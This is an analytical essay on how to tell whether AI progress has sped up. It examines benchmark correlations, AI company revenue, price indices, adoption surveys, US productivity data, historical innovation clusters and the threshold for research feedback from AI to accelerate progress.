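Each domain needs its own baseline period to show whether it has accelerated. Mathematics has a very fast doubling time of 75 days, but it could have been improving that quickly all along. A slow domain, such as unreasoned answers, may have sped up from an even slower pace. *Think Fast* points out that the 50% horizon is mostly noise on benchmarks where success hardly depends on how long a task takes humans, so some domains can't usefully be given a doubling time.

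Even in programming, WeirdML showed no speed-up in 2024, and there is little evidence outside mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most evidence on reasoning techniques comes from a few domains and calls for tests in others, such as law, to see how far the gains extend. For most kinds of work, nobody has a long enough data series to test whether the pace of progress has changed.

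### Dependence between benchmarks

If ten benchmarks speed up together, the speedups may share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations. The few models behind all ten results come from a handful of companies with similar training methods, and most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can check. Ott and colleagues give an older example of a shared cause, in which methods from computer vision spread to language processing and later methods spread the other way.

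A simple formula shows how much information is left. Suppose n benchmarks have equally noisy estimates of the change in pace, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent benchmarks:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors on each pair of benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide only about as much as 2. Testing the same models on more benchmarks adds little once shared errors account for most of the uncertainty.

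Suppose each of ten benchmarks has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more benchmarks give a false alarm is less than one in ten thousand. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to about one in fifty.

Benchmark scores are highly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the differences in scores from 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explained 95% of the variation across 23 cybersecurity tasks, though the analysis included only ten models.

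*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) converts such results into an effective number of dimensions. The number is 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...), where each λ is the share of the variation that one component explains. It is 1 if one component explains all the variation and 6 if six components explain equal shares. The six benchmarks on a popular leaderboard gave only 1.7, and two of them ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

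These figures can't replace the correlation ρ in the formula above, because they measure how good the models are, not how their pace of improvement changed. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate strongly across a wide range of models, even if progress on one speeds up and progress on the other doesn't. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. To measure whether benchmarks speed up together, an analyst should subtract each benchmark's trend and correlate what remains, using only models near the frontier.

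*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported an exception to the general pattern. One component explained 90% of the variation in five benchmarks, but scores on a programming test and a difficult knowledge test were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The correlations could be based on as few as five models, so the 0.04 figure may well be a fluke.

If a new training method improves mathematics, programming and law at once, the burst is real even though the gains share a cause. But when benchmark results depend on each other, luck is harder to rule out, and testing more models helps with this. Ten similar benchmarks also provide little evidence about tasks unlike any of them, so it helps to test more varied tasks.

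### Grouping tasks and reporting the share that sped up

One way to allow for dependence is to put similar benchmarks into groups and give each group equal weight. In this invented example, seven of ten benchmarks sped up:

| Group | Benchmarks | Sped up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Images | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Law | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Writing | 1 | 0 | 0% |

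The share is 70% if every benchmark counts equally, but 40% if every group counts equally. The 40% is very uncertain. If the five groups were a random sample of all kinds of task, a result of two out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

Benchmark names are a poor guide for grouping tasks. Sha and Zhao found that the 14 subjects in one knowledge test, which range from biology to economics, measured practically the same thing. A test labeled only as practical programming had eight or nine distinct dimensions. Correlations between the detrended scores are a better basis for grouping, if there are enough models to estimate them. Otherwise, analysts can group tasks by the skills they need and by whether a computer can check the answers, as long as they fix the groups before testing for a change of pace.

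Counting only significant results would lump a benchmark with a short record, such as WeirdML, with one that clearly kept its old pace. A better summary gives separate shares for groups that sped up, groups where the data rule out a meaningful speed-up, and groups where the data are inconclusive.

The analyst can simulate a constant pace on every task to find out how often chance would produce the same overall share. Each simulated model needs a random component that affects all of its scores, and separate noise for each benchmark. Drawing every score independently would count one lucky model as many separate pieces of evidence.

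## Looking for a burst in economic data

Economic data can help where benchmarks are weakest, because customers pay for AI to do many kinds of work that can't be graded automatically. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest one to game. Some economic series respond to better AI within weeks and others take years, and each can show a false burst for its own reasons. The table below lists the fastest to respond first.

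| Series | What a burst would look like | What can imitate one |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Individual companies grow faster than before | A fast-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, or a company changes how it counts sales |
| Prices | The price of a given level of ability falls faster | A price war, a new data source, a few cheap models |
| Adoption | The share of firms using AI rises faster on an unchanged question | A broader question |
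| Output per developer | Developers finish more software that people use | Developers produce more code |
| Industry productivity | Industries that use AI heavily speed up and others do not | A short-lived rise in demand |
| National productivity | Output per hour grows faster for several years | One strong quarter, weak hiring, revised data |

### Revenue and the composition effect

Total revenue can accelerate even if no company does. Suppose that firm A starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while firm B starts with 1 and grows tenfold:

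| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 428.8 | 1,000 | 1,428.8 | 6.4-fold |

Total revenue growth is the average of the two firms' growth rates, weighted by their revenue at the start of each year. Firm B's weight rises from 9% to 22% and then 45%, which pulls the average towards Firm B's rate of ten. If an analyst uses the first year's weights throughout, the average stays at 4.1 and the acceleration disappears.

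Todd's growth figures for the leading AI companies, excluding Google, show a similar pattern, with growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Todd attributed the rise to Anthropic's growing share of the total. He left open whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast after overtaking OpenAI.

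The composition effect can't explain all of the rise, though. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue first exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, so Anthropic accounted for less than half of the total in early 2026. If OpenAI's revenue had kept growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, the total could have grown no more than about 6.8-fold a year, so at least one of the companies must have sped up.

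Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about 12 times that of 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second. Over a full year, the first rate would have multiplied revenue by 29 and the second by 36.

In the third quarter, growth fell to 47%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) shows OpenAI growing at almost the same rate:

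| Company | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | 5.0-fold |
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 4.6-fold |
| Total | $18.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 4.8-fold |

When two companies grow equally fast, their shares of the total don't affect the combined growth rate. The combined pace had fallen back to about its 2025 level of 4.7-fold, so the 8-fold pace of early 2026 was a burst that had ended by the summer.

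Growth probably slowed further in the autumn. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, a pace that would multiply it nearly fivefold in a year. But OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If it was also flat in October, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 8% that month, or 2.6-fold a year, though one month is too short to establish a new pace.

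A slowdown in revenue is weak evidence that the models are improving more slowly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. A shortage of computing power could explain more, because a company that is short of chips can sell only as much AI as those chips can run, however good its models are. Todd had predicted that Anthropic would run short, and by the third quarter it was paying high prices for short-term capacity.

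A change in accounting can also look like a burst. In autumn 2026, OpenAI first told investors that its annualised revenue for September was approaching $70 billion, and then that it was almost $50 billion. A source told Reuters that the higher figure came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. OpenAI had begun the year at $20 billion, so the higher figure implies growth of 5.3-fold a year, which looks like an acceleration, while the lower one implies 3.4-fold, which matches the company's earlier trend.

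Annualised revenue is a volatile measure. Many companies calculate it by multiplying one month's sales by twelve, while OpenAI adds a yearly projection of recent usage to its revenue from active subscriptions. If customers try a new model heavily for a few weeks, the projection extends that level of usage over a full year. Quarterly revenue data arrives later but is much harder to inflate in this way.

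### Prices for a given level of ability

If AI research speeds up, the price of any given level of ability should fall faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated this price from the cost of running whole benchmarks between 2024 and 2025. Their equation separates the effect of a model's score from the effect of time:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

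The coefficient β₂ is the change in cost per year at a constant score. For the models that offered the best value, cost fell five- to tenfold a year. In a burst, β₂ would become more negative after the breakpoint.

Composition effects can also make price declines appear to accelerate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. If analysts move on to higher scores as models improve, their estimates of the rate of decline will rise even if the price of each score level falls at a constant rate.

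The estimated rate of change also depends on how the line is fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every...* uses the same data to fit the falling cost of a given score on a programming benchmark in three ways, which differ in the variable they treat as noisy. The fits give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, which correspond to falls of about 30-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold over a year.

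Reaching a given score has become cheaper, but getting frontier results has not. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks, regardless of score, had stayed constant or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Running one programming benchmark in full cost thousands of dollars for some models. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that over the seven years covered by METR's time-horizon chart, models grew 4,000-fold in size and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

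Part of the rise in capability has therefore come from spending more on each task. If developers suddenly raised that spending, frontier capability would jump even if efficiency had not improved. An analyst can check for this by comparing the best scores over time at a fixed cost per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that expensive results soon become cheap, so high costs may delay the practical effect of a burst but not prevent it.

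#### Two artefacts in a price index

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index for the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. It uses hedonic regression to estimate how price depends on capability, then tracks the monthly change in the price of a model of constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year.

Even that rate is uncertain because it depends on the spacing of the capability scale, so the ECI's missing-unit problem also affects this economic estimate. Leaving out six benchmarks that Zhu suspected had leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated rate of decline by about a third in Zhu's main analysis and by more than half in another.

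The first artefact came from a change of source. Zhu took prices up to July 2026 from archived web pages and August prices from live ones. Including August raised the estimated decline from 40% to 52% a year, although the median price of models found in both July and August didn't change. Zhu's first version used the higher figure, and the revised version leaves out August.

The second concerns the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model needs. Here the result reverses with the window:

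| Months covered | Change in price per year | 95% interval for the change in log price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The three estimates also differ in how much data each regression uses at a time. Every interval includes zero, so the estimates do not establish that prices rose steeply and then began to fall steeply, even though reading them in sequence would suggest it. The token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the first version's claim about the price per task.

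Another possible signal is a rise in the price of computing power, since companies should be willing to pay more for a chip if AI can do more valuable work on it. Todd found that rental prices, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A shortage of chips or data centres would also raise prices, so this is better evidence of strong demand than of faster research.

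### How many firms use AI

Adoption responds more slowly than revenue because firms have to change how they work. Like a benchmark score, the share of firms using AI tends to follow an S-shaped curve, so faster growth in the middle of the curve isn't a burst.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, which also covers office work such as marketing and accounting. The share answering yes went from about 10% to about 18% within weeks, which would look like a burst in adoption to anyone who joined the two series.

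On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026). The change of wording added as many percentage points as sixteen months of growth at that pace would. The new series is too short to have a baseline period, so it can't yet show whether adoption has sped up.

The share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much each firm uses it. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's twelve-month revenue had grown about 13-fold in a year, while spending by existing customers had grown about ninefold. If Anthropic calculated both figures on the same basis, roughly two thirds of its revenue came from customers it had a year earlier. A burst in spending by existing customers would hardly appear in a survey that records only whether a firm uses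 AI.

The same filing shows how a threshold can exaggerate adoption. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Many of those added may have already been customers whose spending grew past $100,000.

### Output per developer

Programming is where AI should affect output first, since models are good at it and developers adopted them early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan (2026) describes the work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

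As slope ratios, these results would be 2.8 and 1.3, so software development has had a large burst by one measure and a modest one by the other. Part of the gap could be a delay, because code written this month may belong to a product released next year. But some of it is probably permanent, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix it, and a developer who can produce code easily may produce more than the product needs. Downloads are also limited by the time people have for new software, which doesn't increase just because there is more of it.

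The most useful measure would be the amount of finished work at constant quality, but that is difficult to count, and surveys are a poor substitute. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on real tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is a reason to distrust surveys about any AI tools, including the polls at Anthropic.

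Company statistics can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Neither figure measures how much more a developer accomplishes. Revenue per employee rises whenever sales grow faster than staff, and much of Anthropic's growth required buying enormous amounts of computing power. The share of code written by AI can rise from 80% to 90% without the company building anything faster.

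### Industry productivity

If better AI is making workers more productive, productivity growth should rise more in industries that use it heavily than in other industries. Comparing industries removes influences on the whole economy, such as interest rates. It is also much more informative than a national average, which dilutes a burst in a small part of the economy. If industries producing 10% of output raised their productivity growth from 3% a year to 6%, national productivity growth would increase by only about 0.3 percentage points.

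The composition effect also appears when economists add industries together. Suppose half of all hours go to an industry that produces $50 an hour and half to one that produces $100. If 5% of all hours move from the first to the second, average output rises 3.3%, from $75 to $77.50 an hour, even though neither industry has become more productive.

The available industry evidence gives some support to the idea that AI contributed to the US productivity pickup. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* describes a 2025 analysis in which the bank Goldman Sachs found that the pickup was concentrated in technology and related fields, including research, engineering and consulting. These are among the industries with the best uses for AI. But Goldman thought it premature to credit AI with the whole acceleration. The pickup was also more evident at the fastest-growing "superstar"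 companies, which had been investing in software and cloud computing for years before language models became useful.

### How economists detect a national change

National productivity, or output per hour worked, is the most important of these series and the slowest to respond. Its large short-term movements hide the trend. One way to look for the trend is to fit a regime-switching model, in which the economy is always in either a slow-growth or a fast-growth regime. The model estimates the growth rate of each regime, how often the economy switches, and the probability that it is now in the fast-growth regime.

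Suppose that productivity grows by 1.5% a year in the slow regime and 3% in the fast one, with random scatter of one percentage point. A year of 3% growth is then about three times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. If the initial probability of the fast regime is 5% and we ignore the chance of another switch, one such year raises it to 14%, two years to 33% and five years to 94%.

*Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2007) shortened the wait by adding other series. Growth theory implies that a lasting rise in productivity should also raise workers' pay and consumption. People who expect higher incomes may start spending more immediately, while a temporary boom should affect consumption less. If a second series in the invented example were as informative as the first and had independent noise, the probability after two years would be 83% instead of 33%.

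Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of past changes in regime. They estimated that, with the other series added, their method would have detected the US acceleration of the mid-1990s within two years.

US productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice as fast as in the two decades before. Forecasters at the time were slower to recognize this burst, and van Norden's account shows that they did not raise their long-run estimates until it was about half over. The end was also hard to spot. Kahn and Rich still found a strong trend in 2006, although economists now usually date the slowdown to about 2004. A two-year delay is good for detecting a change in national productivity, but it is a large part of a nine-year burst and can be longer than a short one.

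### The productivity J-curve

A real advance in AI might lower measured productivity at first. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a major new technology requires investments that national accounts mostly miss, such as new procedures, training and reorganised departments.

1. A firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year.
2. It assigns 10 of them to redesigning the business around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but nobody counts it as output.
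3. Later all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units with the new methods. Measured productivity rises from 0.9 to 1.1 units per worker, or by 22%.

The true gain from beginning to end is 10%, but official data would first show a slump and then a burst more than twice as large as that gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after counting the investments that accompanied computer hardware and software, the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official statistics.

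The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity is weak. It is also a convenient excuse, since weak productivity is equally compatible with AI having little effect. To tell delayed gains from little effect, economists need evidence that firms are making hidden investments and that the firms that invested most improve later.

### The latest US figures

US productivity grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That would be fast if it lasted, but productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Annualised growth was also 2.1% in the second quarter, so it must have averaged only about 1.4% in the two quarters before that.

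The gap between the annualised quarterly rate and the yearly rate was wider a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annualised 4.9%, but at 1.9% over the year. Headlines usually give the annualised figure, which multiplies the noise of a single quarter by about four.

Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1% three months later. That change of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the difference in annual productivity growth between the previous business cycle (1.5%, from 2007 to 2019) and the current one (2.2%, since late 2019).

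Here too, whether there appears to be a burst depends on the baseline. The latest yearly growth figure, 2.1%, is clearly higher than growth from 2007 to 2019, but slightly below the average for the current cycle, which began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. If AI has caused a burst since that release, it hasn't yet raised growth above the current cycle's average.

### The dispute over AI's part

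In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the United States was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and beginning to see the benefits. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. Whether the first official figures, published in March, support him depends on how annual growth is measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found growth of 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. But average productivity in 2025 was only 2.2% higher than in 2024, compared with a 3.0% rise the year before, according to CME Group's *US* data. By that measure, productivity growth slowed while the use of AI was spreading.

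Spending on AI can raise measured output before anyone becomes more productive by using it, because building data centres counts as output immediately. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, a Reuters report from January 2026, linked the strong third quarter of 2025 to the AI spending boom. If construction slowed, its contribution to growth would fade, regardless of AI's effect on other firms' productivity.

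Weak hiring is another explanation. Economists told Reuters that trade and immigration policy had reduced both the supply of workers and the demand for them. Hours worked rose at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2026, while output rose at a rate of 3.7%. AI could produce that pattern by letting firms grow without hiring, but so could uncertainty about the future, if it leads businesses to put off hiring until they have to.

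The industry data don't settle whether AI raised productivity. Goldman's finding supports some role for AI. Manufacturing productivity rose by just 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and the gain came mostly from other sectors, where one would expect language models to help first. But a good quarter for services is not evidence that AI was the reason. A stronger test would compare the change in productivity at firms or industries that adopted AI with the change over the same period at similar ones that adopted it later.

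The AI business is still small relative to the US economy, which makes a large national effect so far less likely but doesn't rule one out. The $27 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earned in the third quarter equals about a third of 1% of US output, and some of their customers are abroad. AI could be worth several times what customers pay for it and still add only a percentage point or so to the level of output, spread over several years.

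### Nordhaus's tests for acceleration

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a much larger change, in which information technology makes economic growth accelerate without an obvious limit. In his model, this depends on how easily computing can substitute for other inputs. If it substitutes easily, the economy shifts towards computing, the input that is improving fastest, and growth speeds up. If computing mainly complements other inputs, slow-improving work such as personal care or construction takes up a growing share of spending and holds growth back.

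Computing's share of spending shows which case applies. If the price of computing halves and buyers more than double the quantity they use, its share of their spending rises, as it should if computing can replace other things. If they buy only a little more, its share falls. Nordhaus also tested whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital's share of income was rising, and whether information technology was becoming a larger part of the capital stock.

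Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that an acceleration would still have been many decades away. His data predate today's language models, so they are more useful as a baseline for judging the present than as evidence about it.

Recent figures make some of the tests look more favourable to acceleration. Spending on AI has risen sharply while the price of a given ability has fallen. Easy substitution would produce this pattern, but demand for almost any successful new product grows quickly at first. Labour's share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A falling labour share usually means a rising capital share, but market power and workers' weak bargaining position can also reduce labour's share, and the decline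 began long before AI could have had much effect.

Accelerating productivity growth is the most direct of the tests, and the economy still does not show it. Productivity growth of 2.1% a year is well below the rate during the surge from 1995 to 2004, which ended without leading to sustained acceleration.

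## Judging whether a burst will continue

We can establish that AI progress has sped up without knowing how long the faster pace will last. The American productivity surge that began in 1995, for example, was real but ended after nine years. If breakthroughs make other breakthroughs easier, a cluster of them raises the chance of more. If the cluster reflects luck or a one-off input, such as a new training method, the pace will return to its earlier level.

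A burst may fade even if its breakthroughs lead to others. Suppose a field usually has four breakthroughs a year and then has nine. If the extra five were luck, the best forecast for the next year is four. If each extra breakthrough leads on average to half of another one a year later, the forecasts for the next three years are 6.5, 5.3 and 4.6, so the burst fades gradually. It sustains itself only if each breakthrough leads on average to at least one more.

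### The search for clusters of inventions

Economists have argued about clusters of innovations since Joseph Schumpeter's *Business Cycles* (1939), which traced long economic upswings to radical innovations. In *Long Waves*, Silverberg (2003) points out that Schumpeter expected a radical innovation to attract a swarm of imitators and improvements. Later economists tested whether unrelated radical innovations arrive together and attributed the idea to Schumpeter, but he had not claimed this.

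Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that basic innovations, the kind that create new industries, cluster in depressions. In his account, companies neglect new inventions while existing products are profitable, and try something radical when falling profits force them to. Even if Mensch was right, such a cluster would not predict more breakthroughs, because the slump causes it rather than the earlier innovations.

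Critics objected to Mensch's data, which came from a 1958 collection that was never meant to be a representative sample and mostly covered inventions, not their arrival on the market. Alfred Kleinknecht later supported Mensch with a larger list that combined several collections. But he counted an innovation more than once if it appeared in several of them, and he used tests designed for normally distributed data, which yearly counts of rare events are not. He also compared periods chosen to match supposed long waves, which can pick out years that were busy by chance.

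Silverberg and Verspagen (2000), in *Breaking the Waves*, tried to fix these problems. They merged two lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date given for it. The series runs from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. Their null model was a Poisson process, in which innovations arrive independently, at a rate that can rise smoothly over the decades. They compared it with a negative binomial model, which adds a random disturbance to the rate:

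variance = mean + α × mean²

If α is zero, this is the Poisson model. With a mean of 2 and an α of 0.5, the variance is 4 and about 6% of years have six or more innovations, compared with a variance of 2 and under 2% of years in the Poisson model.

The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so innovations arrived more unevenly than a smoothly rising rate would explain. But Silverberg reports that tests found no evidence of regular cycles or of persistence (a tendency for busy periods to continue). Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

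de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, used the same series and reached a different conclusion. They fitted a Poisson model with a steady growth trend, and tried adding waves of every length from 1 to 66 years. The best fits were at 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, and they took the combined pattern as confirmation that innovations cluster.

This is much weaker evidence than five cycles would suggest. When de Groot and Franses fitted all five waves together, the 13-year and 34-year waves were not significant. Correcting for 66 attempts lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.08%, and only the 61-year wave meets it. The record covers just three and a half waves of that length. The apparent 61-year wave could also be part of a curved trend, which Silverberg and Verspagen found in the data but de Groot and Franses did not include.

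The history of invention therefore gives little reason to expect one busy period to produce another. But these innovations were rare and came from unrelated industries, and a weak effect could easily be missed in a series with so few events per year. AI researchers share methods, so one advance can make the next easier. Silverberg describes a later model in which each innovation makes neighbouring technologies reachable, so innovations cluster both in time and by type. If clusters arise this way, they should last longer within a single field than across the whole economy.

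### Hot streaks in careers

Streaks are easier to find in individual careers. *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu et al., 2018) studied the work of thousands of artists, film directors and scientists. A person's most successful works came close together more often than they would have in a random order. Most people had such a streak, but usually only one. It began at an unpredictable point in the sequence of their works, and they produced no more works than usual while it lasted.

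Streaks in individual careers are weak evidence about whether a whole field will keep advancing quickly. If thousands of researchers have streaks that start at random, about the same number will be in one at any time, so the streaks will average out. A researcher in the middle of a streak also can't tell from an average over finished careers how much of the streak is left.

The comparison with career streaks works slightly better for AI than for most fields, because only a few companies set the records and a streak at one of them can move the frontier. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. If company streaks resemble career streaks, they are temporary and hard to predict, which is a reason to expect a burst at one company to end.

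### Feedback from AI to AI research

A burst is more likely to continue if something specific to AI keeps driving progress. A new training method can produce gains for years as developers adapt it to one kind of task after another, though the gain from first adapting it to each kind comes only once. Success also attracts money for chips and staff. And AI, unlike most technologies, can do part of the research that improves it.

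Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this last effect has to be. They measure the quality of AI methods by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to reach the same capability. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, the growth of efficiency speeds up only if

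a + b × c > 1

Each letter is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements. If ideas get harder to find, a is below 1.
- b is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new improvements.
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

Suppose a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, for a total of 0.9. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement becomes 1.87 times as large. That is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 7%. If b × c is 0.7 instead, the yearly improvement becomes 2.14 times as large and the growth rate rises by 7%. The growth rate therefore rises only if help from AI more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

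This condition determines whether progress would keep accelerating without more researchers and chips. A burst can continue without meeting it if companies keep adding both. AI help below the threshold still speeds up progress.

#### Where the threshold lies

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

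The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points that models gain when training compute rises by a factor of about 2.7. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means that a model one ECI point better than the last would have to make the company's research over about 15% more productive.

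Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity when it came out. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude, which is equivalent to 9% per point compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

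The threshold is itself very uncertain. It changes a great deal with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, for which the paper cites several estimates. If research effort still triples each year, they imply these thresholds:

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
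| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the fastest rate, a gain of 9% would be enough. The estimates cover different parts of the training process, so they aren't interchangeable, but the finding that AI is below the threshold depends on which one is right. The threshold could also be higher than estimated. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithms are not improving any faster, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

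The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They had considered many reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, and found none of the evidence overwhelming.

Crossing the threshold would still not make progress infinitely fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord stresses the time needed for each round of the loop, from a better model to the research it helps with and on to the next model. If every round takes four months, progress can accelerate with each round but can't become infinite by any fixed date. The rounds would have to keep shrinking towards zero for that to happen. An endless series of rounds lasting 4, 2, 1, 0.5 months and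 so on would fit into eight months.

### From more code to faster research

The effect of AI on research productivity is the hardest part of the condition to measure, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate how much faster the company's researchers had become.

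If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work contribute to research multiplicatively, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Kwa found that this estimate barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, people would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If they are easy to substitute, people would spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller increase in speed would explain the extra code.

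The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, and people now use it to build small conveniences they would never have programmed by hand. If half of the new code is surplus, the real increase is fourfold and researchers are twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, although some of his colleagues thought he was inferring too much from a single metric.

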